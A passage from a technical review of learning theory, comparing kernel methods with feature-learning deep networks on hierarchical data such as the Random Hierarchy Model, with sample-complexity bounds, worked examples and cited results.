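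*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) compares two ways of predicting the next symbol. An n-gram model counts how often each symbol follows each context, so it needs examples of every context. The other learner replaces groups of symbols with the hidden symbols above them. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, there are about 67 million different strings of eight symbols below a third-level symbol, but the correlations that reveal the hidden symbols become detectable with about a million examples. These numbers do not show how many examples a kernel would need, because an n-gram model, unlike a kernel, treats two contexts that differ in one symbol as unrelated.

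There is better evidence that fixed kernels fail on other compositional tasks. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, compared the NTK with an ordinary trained network on two kinds of target. On smooth targets, the kernel matched or outperformed the network. On sparse parities, where the label is the product of a few ±1 variables among many, a two-layer network had a test error four to six orders of magnitude lower than the kernel.

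Their explanation resembles what happens in the small grammar. The target is easy to build in a few steps, but when written as a sum of the kernel's components, it consists mainly of those with small eigenvalues. The experiments do not test whether depth matters, because a two-layer network was enough. Their theoretical example, a sawtooth function that repeatedly folds the input, needs depth to be represented compactly. However, Ganguli and Constantinescu point out that gradient descent also fails to fit it with moderately deep networks, so the example shows a weakness of the kernel but not that trained networks do better.

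Fixed features sometimes work on hierarchical data. In *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data*, Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello (2026) studied a binary tree whose root is +1 or −1. Each child takes its parent's value, flipped with probability ε. The task is to infer the root from the N values at the bottom. The classifier is linear, so its features are the input values themselves.

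Taking the majority of the bottom values is close to the best possible method when ε is below about 0.146. For ε = 0.05 and ten levels, each of the 1,024 bottom values agrees with the root 67% of the time. The values are correlated, so their majority is less reliable than it would be if they were independent. For a range of noise levels below the threshold, the test error of the trained classifier first drops after a number of examples that grows more slowly than N.

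The RHM is different because a part of the input can be necessary for the label but carry no information about it alone, as the second pair does in the small grammar. How hard the data is for a kernel therefore depends less on whether a tree generated it than on how much of the label depends on combinations of parts. Garnier-Brun and colleagues note that theories of learning in the limit of large inputs have not yet covered models like the RHM.

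## Can it be proved that a fixed kernel must fail on hierarchical tasks?

This can be proved only for some tasks and in a limited sense. A short linear algebra argument shows that no kernel can fit most members of a large enough family of targets, when failure is measured by squared error. For the Random Hierarchy Model, published theorems show that deep networks succeed but do not show that kernels fail. The same linear algebra does give a lower bound for kernels on the two-level task of the lazy experiment.

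### Counting dimensions

The argument has three premises:

1. With P training examples, a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of the P functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, x_P). The labels determine the weights but not the functions, so every possible prediction lies in a space W of at most P dimensions.
2. The training inputs do not depend on the target. The learner may draw them at random or pick them deliberately, as long as it does so before seeing any labels.
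3. The family of possible targets contains N orthonormal functions. Each has a mean square of 1, and the mean product of any two is zero.

The best approximation to a target within W is its projection onto W, and the squared error is 1 minus the squared length of that projection. Now take a single direction of length 1 in W. Its squared components along the N targets add up to at most 1, because the targets are perpendicular axes. W has at most P perpendicular directions, so the squared lengths of all N projections add up to at most P. Averaged over the targets,

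squared error ≥ 1 − P/N.

With P = 1 and N = 3, for example, W is a line through the origin of a three-dimensional space. If the line lies along one axis, it fits the target on that axis perfectly and misses the other two completely. The average error over the three targets is 2/3 whatever the line's direction.

Hsu presents this proof in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) and notes that the argument has appeared many times, including in a 1993 paper by Andrew Barron. Hsu also gives a bound for targets that are not exactly orthogonal, which divides N by 1 + √S, where S is the sum of the squared correlations over all ordered pairs of different targets. With 1,000 targets and correlations of 0.001, S is about 1, so the bound is about half its value for orthogonal targets. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) contains a sharper version for correlated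 targets.

The result holds even if the kernel has infinitely many features. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, prove that the first premise covers every learning rule that trades off training error against the size of the weights, including ridge regression and exact fitting. Their bounds also allow a random kernel, such as the NTK of a finite network at random initialization.

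### Parities of ten bits

Suppose that the input consists of 30 bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of 10 of them. The learner does not know which 10. There are 30,045,015 possible choices, and the corresponding parity functions are orthonormal. With a million examples, the average squared error of any kernel method is therefore at least

1 − 1,000,000/30,045,015 ≈ 0.967,

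while predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1. An average error of 0.1 takes at least 27 million examples.

The examples contain enough information to identify the right bits. A wrong choice agrees with each label only half the time, so after 50 examples it is very unlikely that any wrong choice still fits them all. If the labels contain no errors, solving linear equations modulo 2 finds the right bits quickly.

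Hsu also considers learners that can choose their training inputs. Efficient algorithms can then learn a parity of k out of d bits from a number of examples polynomial in k and log d. Kernel methods do not gain this advantage, because the bound holds for every choice of inputs.

### A family of targets or a single one

The bound is an average over a family of targets, so it doesn't rule out a kernel that works well on one of them. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* that for any fixed target, some kernel learns it trivially. If the target is φ, the kernel K(x, x') = φ(x)φ(x') has φ as its only feature and learns it from one example. Choosing this kernel requires knowing the target in advance, so a useful impossibility result has to concern a family of targets and a kernel that does not depend on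 which one is correct.

For some kernels, symmetry makes the bound on the average error hold for each target. The NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the dot product of the inputs, so reordering the bits in the same way in every input does not change the kernel's value. With random training inputs, its expected error must therefore be the same for all 30,045,015 parities, and the bound of 0.967 applies to each. A deep convolutional kernel does not have this symmetry, since it favours parities whose bits lie in one small meta-patch.

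### Squared error and classification error

A prediction can have a large squared error and still give the right class. If the labels are +1 and −1 and a method always predicts 0.01 times the correct label, its squared error is 0.98, but the sign of its prediction is always right. The dimension-counting bound therefore does not show that a kernel misclassifies anything.

Kamath and colleagues found that this gap is hard to close. For targets that copy one of n bits, they proved that a kernel needs a number of examples proportional to n to get a small classification error, which is still modest, whereas a direct search needs only about log n. They also showed that a bound growing faster than any power of n for an explicit family, such as the parities, would settle a long-standing question about the size of circuits with two layers of threshold gates, which was still open in 2020. They suggested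 that this may explain why work comparing networks with kernels had focused on squared error.

### Targets that gradient descent can reach

Gradient descent on networks also fails to learn parities with balanced bits, as in the earlier experiment with 5 hidden bits out of 128, so these parities do not separate trained networks from kernels. Malach and colleagues proved a general result that explains this failure. If a network's output starts at zero and gradient descent on noisy gradient estimates reaches a small error, then the network's tangent kernel must already do better than predicting zero, by a margin that shrinks no faster than a power of the problem's parameters. On balanced parities of many bits, no kernel of reasonable size has such a margin.

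A separation therefore needs targets that a kernel can predict slightly better than chance, an advantage that feature learning can then build on. Malach and colleagues constructed one by mixing two kinds of input. In one kind, all bits are balanced, and in the other, each bit has a mean of 1/2, so it equals +1 three quarters of the time. The label is the product of k bits in both cases.

For biased inputs with k = 5, the mean product of the label and a bit is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 if the bit is relevant, but only (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 if it is irrelevant. Gradient descent can use this difference to find the relevant bits. The paper's model then multiplies them and reaches zero error. No kernel of reasonable size does much better than predicting zero, because the balanced inputs are still as hard for it as before. Malach and colleagues designed the model for this task, so the theorem shows that a separation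 is possible but does not cover ordinary networks.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved a separation for a more standard network in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019). The network has three layers and a shortcut connection that passes the first hidden layer's output directly to the readout. Their targets have the form F(x) + α·G(F(x)), where F is a simple function, G is more complicated and α is small. In the comparison with kernels, F consists of linear functions and G of polynomials of degree k.

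- The network first learns F approximately and then uses it to learn G(F), so it needs a number of examples proportional to d, with a factor that depends on α. Stochastic gradient descent reaches an error of order α^3.9, whatever the distribution of the inputs.
- A kernel method has to learn G(F) directly as a polynomial of degree k in all d variables. If the network needs N examples, then for some simple input distributions, every kernel method with on the order of N^(k/2) examples has an error above α² on at least 99% of the targets.

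For α = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the errors are about 0.0001 for the network and 0.01 for the kernel. The kernel does not fail completely, because it can still learn the main part F. In the maximal RHM, by contrast, the part of the label that depends on combinations of patches accounts for most of the variance. The proof also requires training both hidden layers together. If the first layer were trained alone and then frozen, the second layer might be unable to correct the first layer's errors of order α.

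### The degree barrier

For inputs without any special directions, a kernel that depends only on the dot product of the inputs needs about d^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k, as the fully connected kernel did for products of random bits. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) gives bounds for general linear methods on random bits and Gaussian inputs, and the degree of the target also determines the number of examples needed there.

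A simple internal structure in the polynomial does not reduce the number of examples a kernel needs. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a polynomial of degree 4 made by composing two quadratic steps. A kernel needs about d⁴ examples to learn it, or 100 million for d = 100, the same as for an unstructured polynomial of degree 4. Methods that recover the intermediate step could need far fewer.

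Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, showed how this barrier weakens when the data have a few dominant directions. In their model, the target depends only on d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs vary more along these directions than along the rest. Let r² be the ratio of the two variances. The number that determines the cost for a kernel is then not d but

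D = max(d₀, d/r²).

They proved that with a number of examples between D^ℓ and D^(ℓ+1), kernel ridge regression learns the part of the target up to degree ℓ and nothing beyond it. The theorem applies to smooth kernels that depend only on the dot product, in the limit of large d. For d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, ignoring constants and logarithms, a polynomial of degree 3 needs the following numbers of examples:

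| Variance ratio r² | D | Examples for degree 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no dominant directions) | 1,024 | 1.1 billion |
| 16 | 64 | 262,144 |
| 64 or more | 16 | 4,096 |

In the last row, the kernel performs as well as one designed with knowledge of which 16 directions matter. This explains how kernels can compete with networks on some image tasks, since both the variation in images and the information about their labels are concentrated in coarse, low-frequency patterns. Ghorbani and colleagues tested the idea by adding high-frequency noise to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, which made the inputs vary more evenly in all directions. A two-layer network and the kernels had similar accuracy without noise, but the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the network as the noise increased.

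Kernels get no such help from the RHM when every string is a valid input. The symbols are then independent and equally likely, so one-hot inputs vary equally in all directions, except that the entries of each symbol's vector always sum to 1. But the theorem of Ghorbani and colleagues does not settle whether a fixed kernel must fail here, because a convolutional kernel depends on the dot products of separate patches and so can learn some polynomials more easily than others of the same degree.

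### Compositional functions and trees

Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, studied generalised additive functions, which are compositional functions of the form h(g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)), with a fixed number of variables and noisy labels. They proved that regression with any mean-zero Gaussian process, the Bayesian counterpart of kernel ridge regression, converges more slowly than the best possible method by a factor that grows as a power of P.

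Schmidt-Hieber had shown in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (2020) that deep networks with few nonzero weights can learn compositional functions at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent of this rate depends on how many variables each step of the composition combines, not on d. The theorem applies to networks that fit the data nearly as well as any in their class, but it does not show that gradient descent finds them. The two results show that kernels are not optimal for these functions, but they do not prove that ordinary training does better.

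Rawal and Vishwanath (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning*, applied the counting argument to trees. The input is one of the N leaves of a tree, and the targets are N − 1 orthonormal contrasts, each comparing the branches below one node. If the predictions lie in a space of k dimensions, the average squared error is at least 1 − k/(N − 1). A binary tree with ten levels has 1,024 leaves, so with k = 100 the average error is at least 0.90.

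This does not transfer to the RHM, where an input is the whole string of leaves rather than a single leaf. It also does not separate kernels from networks, because 512 of the 1,023 contrasts in the binary tree compare just two sibling leaves, and no method can learn such a contrast without seeing at least one of the two. Rawal and Vishwanath note that efficient learners can still exist for more specific families of targets on the same tree.

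### What is established for the Random Hierarchy Model

Ren and colleagues proved that deep networks can learn the RHM from about m^L examples. For shallow models, they cite a figure of about m^(s^L), which is exponential in the input length, but this is a heuristic bound supported by experiments. Tabanelli and colleagues also describe the evidence for the separation as empirical in a November 2026 version of their paper.

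The shallow formula can only be a rough guide, because it can exceed P_max, the number of distinct inputs. The two are equal if s = 2 and n_c = m. For s = 3, L = 2 and m = n_c = 8, the formula gives 8⁹, or about 134 million examples, although only 8⁵ = 32,768 distinct inputs exist.

We can derive a more precise bound for the task in the lazy experiment, which has two levels, s = 2 and v = m = n_c = 8. All 4,096 strings are valid inputs, so the training inputs carry no information about the rules, as the counting argument requires. Let the target be the indicator function of one chosen class minus its mean, 1/8. The targets given by different random rules are not orthonormal, but we can calculate how much of the target's variance lies along each direction in function space, averaged over all rules.

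The space has 4,096 dimensions, one for each input. Think of an input as two pairs of symbols, with 64 possibilities for each pair. Renaming the 64 pairs in any way gives an equally likely set of rules, and this symmetry determines how the variance is distributed:

- About 23.5% of it lies in a space of 191 dimensions. This contains the functions that depend on a single pair, their sums, and the functions that are nonzero only when the two pairs are identical.
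- The other 76.5% is spread over the remaining 3,905 dimensions. Functions that stay the same when the two pairs swap places get about 0.022% each, and functions that change sign get about 0.017% each.

A kernel trained on P examples can therefore capture at most (23.5 + 0.022P)% of the variance. With 512 examples, which is about what a feature-learning network needs for the whole task, the average squared error is at least 65% of the variance. With 2,048 examples, half of all possible inputs, it is at least 31%. These bounds hold for every kernel that does not depend on the rules, including the NTK of any architecture. As v grows, the same calculation shows that a kernel needs on the order of v⁴ examples, compared with v³ for a feature-learning network.

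Like the lazy experiment, the calculation covers only inputs of four symbols, so it does not prove exponential growth with the input length. With fewer synonyms, the set of valid inputs depends on the rules, so the training inputs carry information about the target, which the argument would have to take into account. The bound is on squared error, whereas the lazy experiment measured how often the kernel chose the wrong class.

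## How does a deep network that learns features recover the hierarchy?

A deep network that learns features can recover the hierarchy from the bottom up. It first gives synonymous patches the same representation, so each patch acts as a single symbol and the input becomes s times shorter. It can then repeat this on the shorter input until only the class is left. A gradient calculation explains the first step, experiments with ordinary training show the result of the whole process, and a theorem covers a simplified form of training.

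### One step of gradient descent

Cagnetta and colleagues calculated the first step for a network with one hidden layer that receives only the first patch of each input. The network's input has one entry for each possible patch μ, which is 1 if that patch is present and 0 otherwise. Each hidden neuron therefore has one weight w(μ) per patch, which starts at 1 and equals the neuron's response to that patch. The neuron also has a random, fixed readout weight r_α for each class α. The network uses the mean-field scaling.

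In a very wide network the random readout weights average out, so every class starts with a score of zero and a predicted probability of 1/n_c. The first step then works as follows:

1. An example pushes the score of its own class up in proportion to 1 − 1/n_c and the score of every other class down in proportion to 1/n_c.
2. The example changes only the weight w(μ) of the patch that it contains.
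3. Adding up all P examples, the weight w(μ) changes by the learning rate times

Δ(μ) = Σ_α r_α · [N(μ, α) − N(μ)/n_c] / P.

Here N(μ, α) is the number of training examples of class α that begin with patch μ, and N(μ) is the number across all classes. The bracket is a centred count, which measures how much more often the patch occurs in class α than it would if its occurrences were spread evenly over the classes.

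Synonyms occur equally often in every class, apart from sampling noise, so their weights change by the same amount. In the small grammar, with all 81 inputs as training data, the counts are:

| First pair | Hidden symbol | Counts in classes 1, 2, 3 | Centred counts | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab, ac, ca | d | 6, 3, 0 | 3, 0, −3 | (r₁ − r₃)/27 |
| aa, bb, cc | e | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| ba, bc, cb | f | 0, 3, 6 | −3, 0, 3 | −(r₁ − r₃)/27 |

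For example, a neuron with r₁ = 1.2 and r₃ = −0.6 raises its weights for ab, ac and ca by 0.067 times the learning rate, lowers those for ba, bc and cb by the same amount, and leaves the other three unchanged. The neuron responded identically to all nine pairs before the step, but now has three different responses, one for each hidden symbol, although the training data never contained those symbols.

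With fewer examples, the groups are harder to tell apart. If P = 27, about three examples begin with each pair. The expected counts are then 2, 1 and 0 for a pair that stands for d, and 1, 1 and 1 for a pair that stands for e. Chance shifts each count by about 1, which is as large as the difference between the groups. The same comparison of signal and noise gave P_c = n_c·m^L.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every patch, so its update averages the centred counts over all s^(L−1) positions. This usually does not help the network find the synonyms, because averaging shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. But in the small grammar, sharing weights lets the network apply the groups it found from the first pair to the second pair, which carries no signal of its own.

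Cagnetta and colleagues tested the calculation by training networks with one hidden layer on the first patch, for several values of v, L and n_c. When the number of training examples P was well below P_c, exchanging synonyms changed the hidden representation about as much as exchanging unrelated patches, but when P was well above P_c, exchanging synonyms hardly changed it. The curves for the different tasks coincided when plotted against P/P_c.

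### From nine pairs to three symbols

Once synonyms have the same representation, the second layer receives one of three codes for each pair of letters. It receives the codes for e and d from the input ccab and from the eight other inputs that stand for ed. The second layer therefore has to learn the class of only nine combinations, from dd to ff, instead of 81 strings. A kernel applied to the whole input cannot make this reduction.

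In general, the first level of grouping shortens the input from s^L symbols to s^(L−1). What remains is a Random Hierarchy Model with L − 1 levels, which needs fewer examples because fewer random rules separate its patches from the label. For v = m = n_c = 8, s = 2 and L = 3:

| Stage | Symbols in the sequence | Examples needed to group its patches |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | n_c·m³ = 4,096 |
| After one level of grouping | 4 | n_c·m² = 512 |
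| After two levels | 2 | n_c·m = 64 |

Learning the first level takes by far the most training examples, so a training set large enough for it is also large enough for all the others.

The table describes which information each layer needs from the one below. It does not give the order in which the layers learn, because ordinary training changes all of them at once.

### How many examples do trained networks need?

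To measure how much training data the whole task requires, Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks matched to the hierarchy, with L hidden layers of filter size s and a linear readout. They used the same scaling and width as for the feature-learning networks in the lazy experiment, and trained all layers together with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Making the networks wider did not change the results. They averaged each result over ten random sets of rules and starting weights. They defined the sample complexity P* as the size of the smallest training set that gave a test error below a tenth of the random-guessing error. For eight classes, that threshold is 8.75%.

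The test error stayed high and then dropped steeply, and the drop occurred at

P* ≈ n_c · m^L.

This law held for different depths L and numbers of synonyms m, regardless of the vocabulary size v. In a separate test with v = 256, m = 23 and L = 2, P* grew in proportion to the number of classes. For these values, the law gives 23² = 529 examples per class, out of 23³ = 12,167 distinct inputs in each class.

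The measured law thus coincides with P_c, which grows only as a power of the input length.

Matching the architecture to the hierarchy helps but is not necessary. Deep fully connected networks, whose architecture does not encode the patches, showed the same steep drop but needed more examples by a factor of about s^L, the input length. These experiments all used s = 2, so the measured factor was 2^L. It did not depend on v, m or n_c, and networks with six layers did about as well as networks with L layers. For v = m = n_c = 8 and three levels, the factor raises the estimate from 4,096 to about 33,000 examples, still far below the 16.8 million possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues observed this factor but did not derive it.

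### Measuring synonymic invariance

A steep drop in the test error does not reveal how the network solves the task. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore measured whether its hidden layers had become insensitive to synonyms. Let f_k(x) be the list of activations in layer k, and let x' be the input x after every level-l group has been replaced with a randomly chosen synonym. The synonymic sensitivity is

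S_{k,l} = (average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x')‖²) / (average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²),

where y is an unrelated input. A value of 0 means that layer k has the same activations for all synonyms. A value near 1 means that exchanging synonyms disturbs it as much as exchanging the whole input.

In the small grammar, replacing both pairs of an input with synonyms changes on average 3.56 of its four letters, while two unrelated inputs differ on average in 2.67. The sensitivity of the raw letters to these synonym exchanges is the ratio of the two numbers, 1.33. A layer that replaced each pair with its hidden symbol would have a sensitivity of 0.

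In the trained convolutional networks, the second layer's sensitivity to input-level synonyms, S_{2,1}, fell from high to low as the training set grew. The training set size P at which it fell varied greatly between tasks, but the curves for different v and L collapsed onto one another when plotted against P/(n_c·m^L). The networks thus became invariant to synonyms at the training set size where they began to generalise.

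In one task with L = 3 and v = m = n_c = 8, layers 2 and above became insensitive to input-level synonyms, and layer l + 1 was the first to become insensitive to synonyms of level l. Invariance to synonyms at every level appeared at the same training set size, as expected if the first level is the bottleneck.

The first layer generally cannot be invariant to synonyms, because it starts by taking a weighted sum of separate letter codes. A neuron gives all synonyms the same sum only if its v·s weights satisfy v·(m − 1) equations. With v = m = 8 and s = 2, that is 56 equations for 16 weights. The one-step calculation avoids this problem by giving every patch its own input.

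These measurements compare networks trained on datasets of different sizes, so they do not show in which order a single network acquires the invariances during training. They also do not prove that the invariance causes the low error. But the one-step calculation gives a reason why gradient descent should produce the invariance and predicts the training set size at which it appears.

### A theorem for training one layer at a time

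Ren and colleagues proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the Random Hierarchy Model from about m^((1+o(1))L) examples, where o(1) vanishes as the input length grows. This number of examples matches the measured law up to smaller factors. The network's width and the number of gradient steps are polynomial in m^L and the other parameters of the task.

The proof rests on three conditions under which layer-by-layer training can learn a hierarchical target:

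- **Correlation.** The output must be correlated with its lower-level parts, so that the first layer can learn something useful before the others have learned anything. In the RHM, patches that are not synonyms have different class probabilities.
- **Clean signal.** A lower layer must not overfit the part of the target that belongs to higher layers, because later layers cannot repair the damage. In the RHM, once a patch is given, any remaining imprecision in its representation is independent of the label, so a layer cannot exploit it to fit the label.
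- **Identifiability.** A layer that fits the label as well as it can must end up with features that the next layer can use. In the RHM, the best prediction from a patch is its list of class probabilities, which is the same for synonyms and different for other patches.

The theorem assumes that the correlation has a minimum size: the class probabilities of two patches at distance l from the label must differ by at least a constant times m^(−l/2). It also assumes that no patch is too rare in the first position. With m = 8, the difference at three levels is on the order of 0.044. The error of an estimated probability shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a difference of m^(−L/2) takes on the order of m^L examples. Ren and colleagues showed that randomly drawn rules satisfy these assumptions with high probability if the first symbol of each group is balanced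 and if m, s and the vocabulary size all grow like the logarithm of the input length.

Small errors in one layer do not grow as they pass through later layers, because the random features in each layer map nearby codes to nearly the same vector and distant codes to nearly perpendicular ones. The accuracy a layer needs depends only logarithmically on the accuracy required in the layer above it.

The guarantee describes growth rates, and the sample sizes it gives are too large to be useful for small tasks. The bound multiplies m^L by v²·m²·s·L. For v = m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, the product is 12.6 million examples before any constants or logarithms, while the task has only 16.8 million inputs.

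The training procedure also differs from the one in the experiments:

| | Theorem | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Order | one layer at a time, from the input up | all layers together |
| Signal from the label | each layer predicts the label directly | passes back through all later layers |
| Part of the input used | the first patch at each level | the whole input |
| Trained weights | one linear map per layer, on fixed random features | all weights |
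| Optimisation problem | ridge regression, which has a single best solution | no such guarantee |
| Data | fresh examples for each layer | the same examples for all layers |

Using only the first patch loses nothing, since the rules are the same at every position and the first patch of the top level covers the whole input. Ignoring the later layers is a more significant simplification. Untrained later layers would obscure the signal from the label, and the theorem does not explain how ordinary training overcomes this. Layerwise training is also not always sufficient. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li on a different family of targets, where the lower layers can correct their errors only while the higher layers are training. The theorem also assumes that the group size s is known, and Ren and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to hierarchies of unknown shape.

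### When feature learning fails too

All of this depends on correlations between single patches and the label. We can remove them from the small grammar by changing only its top-level rules:

| Class | Its three strings |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | dd, ee, ff |
| Class 2 | de, ef, fd |
| Class 3 | df, ed, fe |

Each hidden symbol now appears exactly once per class in each position. Whichever pair an input begins with, it is equally likely to belong to any class. The centred counts are therefore all zero, so the first gradient step carries no information about the synonyms, however many examples there are. Yet the task is no more complicated than before, since the same two tables of nine entries label all 81 inputs.

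This explains why deep convolutional networks failed on balanced versions of the RHM. For vocabularies larger than two, they stayed near chance even after training on more than 90% of all inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found this with both two and three levels, although the networks had the right architecture and could learn features. Such networks therefore learn the hierarchy only if its lower levels correlate with the labels.

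Depth is also necessary. Cagnetta and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer on the ordinary RHM, with two levels, s = 2 and n_c = m = v. They used the maximal update parametrisation, which allows feature learning. The number of examples needed to reduce the error to 70% of chance level, a much easier goal than the one used for deep networks, was proportional to the number of possible inputs, v⁴. A network with one hidden layer can respond to correlations, but it has no further layer to combine the symbols it detects.

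### Supplying the intermediate labels

If the missing correlations are the obstacle, the training data can provide the intermediate steps. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) studies tasks in which every example has many labels. Some labels are simple functions of the input, others are simple functions of those labels, and so on for any number of levels. For photographs, the labels might range from "curved line" through "wheel" to "car". The learner is given all the labels of each example, but not which ones are simple or how they depend on one another.

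When the only label is the parity of 128 bits, gradient descent has no useful signal to start from. Suppose each example also lists the parities of the 64 neighbouring pairs of bits, of the 32 groups of four, and so on. This gives 127 labels in seven levels, each the product of two bits or two simpler labels. Daniely's theorem covers this case. If every label depends on at most K simpler ones, for a fixed K, layerwise stochastic gradient descent learns all the labels from a number of examples polynomial in the number of labels and the input dimension.

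The network is a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the previous one. As in the work of Ren and colleagues, each layer computes fixed random features and trains only a linear map on top of them. The first trained layer predicts the simplest labels correctly. Later layers push these predictions closer to +1 or −1, until they are accurate enough to serve as inputs for the next level of labels.

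With a million examples, the theorem requires at least 500 layers per level, so more than 3,500 for the seven levels of the parity task. Its bound on the number of examples grows at least as n^(2K+1) for n labels, which is more than 10^10 when n = 127 and K = 2. That is still a tiny fraction of the 2^128 possible inputs.

The hierarchy can be extremely deep. Daniely proved that for any circuit of polynomial size, there is a hierarchy of labels that includes the circuit's output and that the network can learn. Learning from the output alone would be impossible in general, since a circuit can compute a cryptographic function.

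The theorem of Ren and colleagues needs no intermediate labels, because random rules make the class label correlate with the hidden symbols. Daniely's theorem doesn't rely on this correlation, but it requires the intermediate labels. Daniely argues that the internet supplies something similar to these labels through its vast number of simple and complex descriptions. However, the theorem assumes that each example has all of its labels, and Daniely notes that real examples usually come with just one.

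### Sentences whose trees vary

In the standard RHM, the learner can know in advance which symbols belong together. Parley and colleagues removed this help by letting each symbol expand into either two or three symbols, and proposed an algorithm that shows how correlations can also reveal the grouping:

1. For every pair of symbols, measure how strongly its presence next to each other anywhere in the sentence correlates with the label. Two neighbours may share a parent, belong to a group of three, or sit on either side of a boundary. When the vocabulary is large, true pairs have much stronger correlations than the rest.
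2. Keep the pairs with strong correlations and sort them into synonyms by comparing how they correlate with each class.
3. Do the same for groups of three, after subtracting the part of the correlation that comes from a true pair inside the group.
4. Mark every place in the sentence where some rule could have produced the symbols. Some of these marks are accidental, but their effect on the correlations is negligible for a large vocabulary.
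5. Treat the marks as the symbols of the next level and repeat.

Parley and colleagues proved that the algorithm recovers the rules when it has exact correlations and the vocabulary is very large. They then calculated how many sentences are needed to estimate the correlations well enough and conjectured that deep networks need about as many. If each symbol has m₂ rules with two symbols and m₃ with three, and uses a two-symbol rule with probability p₂, the estimate is

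P* ≈ (2/p₂²)^(L−1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1).

For v = 16, m₂ = 4, m₃ = 64, p₂ = 1/2 and three levels, this is about a million sentences of 8 to 27 symbols, up to a constant factor.

They tested the conjecture with convolutional networks whose filters covered four symbols and moved two at a time, so that a filter could contain a whole pair or triple. With three levels and a quarter of pairs and triples valid, the formula predicted that the number of sentences needed would grow as v⁵, and the learning curves for different v coincided after rescaling by that factor. With very few rules, the predicted growth was only v², and transformers also scaled this way. At three levels, a network with separate filters for pairs and triples needed far fewer sentences than a transformer, and the convolutional network fell in between, although all three scaled the same way.

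When there were so many rules that sentences became truly ambiguous, the networks' loss settled at the lowest value any method could reach. The link between the algorithm and the networks remains a conjecture. In particular, Parley and colleagues note that it is unclear how a convolutional network keeps track of which hidden symbols are adjacent when their lengths vary.

### Learning without class labels

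The same mechanism works when the network predicts missing symbols instead of a class, but the network then learns the levels one after another as the training set grows. Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers to predict the last of eight symbols, with v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2. The test loss fell in steps, close to the training set sizes at which correlations with more and more distant symbols became detectable. By their formula, a model that uses only the neighbouring symbol can narrow the last symbol down from 32 candidates to about 8.7 on average, while using the nearest three symbols leaves 3.1 and using all seven leaves 1.7. Transformers given only a short context stopped improving at the corresponding step.

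The higher levels take many examples to learn here because the network has to detect the link between a deep hidden symbol and a single visible one. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) explains this by counting the random rules on the path between the patch to be grouped and the quantity to be predicted. Each rule weakens the correlation and multiplies the number of examples needed by m. With class labels, the longest path has L rules. With masked symbols as targets, learning the highest hidden level takes about v·m^(L+1) examples.

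Suppose instead that the network predicts its own representation of a neighbouring group, at the same level as the patch. The path then always has three rules. It runs up from the patch to its parent, across to the parent's sibling, and down to one of the sibling's symbols. The cost is about v·m³ at every level, and the same examples can serve for all levels. For s = 2, m = 8 and v = n_c = 32, the estimates are:

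| Levels L | Input length | Class labels, n_c·m^L | Masked symbols, v·m^(L+1) | Own representations, v·m³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16,384 | 131,072 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 16 | 131,072 | about 1 million | 16,384 |
| 6 | 64 | about 8.4 million | about 67 million | 16,384 |

The last column covers every hidden level below the class. Learning which top-level groups belong to the same class requires labels, but on the order of v·m labelled examples, 256 here, are then enough. Like predicting the last symbol, the method works only if some strings are invalid.

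Korchinski and colleagues proved the v·m³ rate, up to logarithms, for an algorithm that groups the patches level by level. They then tested neural networks, starting with a stack of small modules. Each module predicts a neighbouring symbol from a patch, clusters its predictions, and passes the cluster labels to the next level as symbols. The stack's sample complexity grew roughly as m³ and did not depend on depth between three and seven levels. The scaling held when gradients could not pass between modules, so that each level learned only from its own predictions.

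The second test used data2vec, an existing method for speech, images and text that has no explicit levels. A student network receives an input with some symbols masked and learns to predict the activations a teacher network computes from the full input. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. On an RHM with four levels, the number of examples data2vec needed grew as about m^2.8, compared with v·m⁵ for transformers of the same size trained to predict the masked symbols. data2vec's representations of synonyms moved closer together at all three hidden levels at training set sizes proportional to v·m³.

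The proposed explanation is that the teacher's activations at first reflect only the visible symbols. Once the student has learned the first hidden level, the teacher acquires it too, and it becomes part of what the student must predict. This argument assumes that the teacher's activations depend linearly on the hidden symbols, which Korchinski and colleagues checked numerically. It also assumes that gradient descent finds any correlation larger than the sampling noise. The result covers only the standard RHM, which has a fixed tree and unambiguous rules.

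## Can anything other than a deep network learn the features?

Methods other than deep networks, including kernels, can learn features as long as they use the labels to adapt those features. For hierarchical data, they have to do this at several levels in turn. A network with one hidden layer learns features only once, which is not enough on the Random Hierarchy Model.

### Learned features without depth

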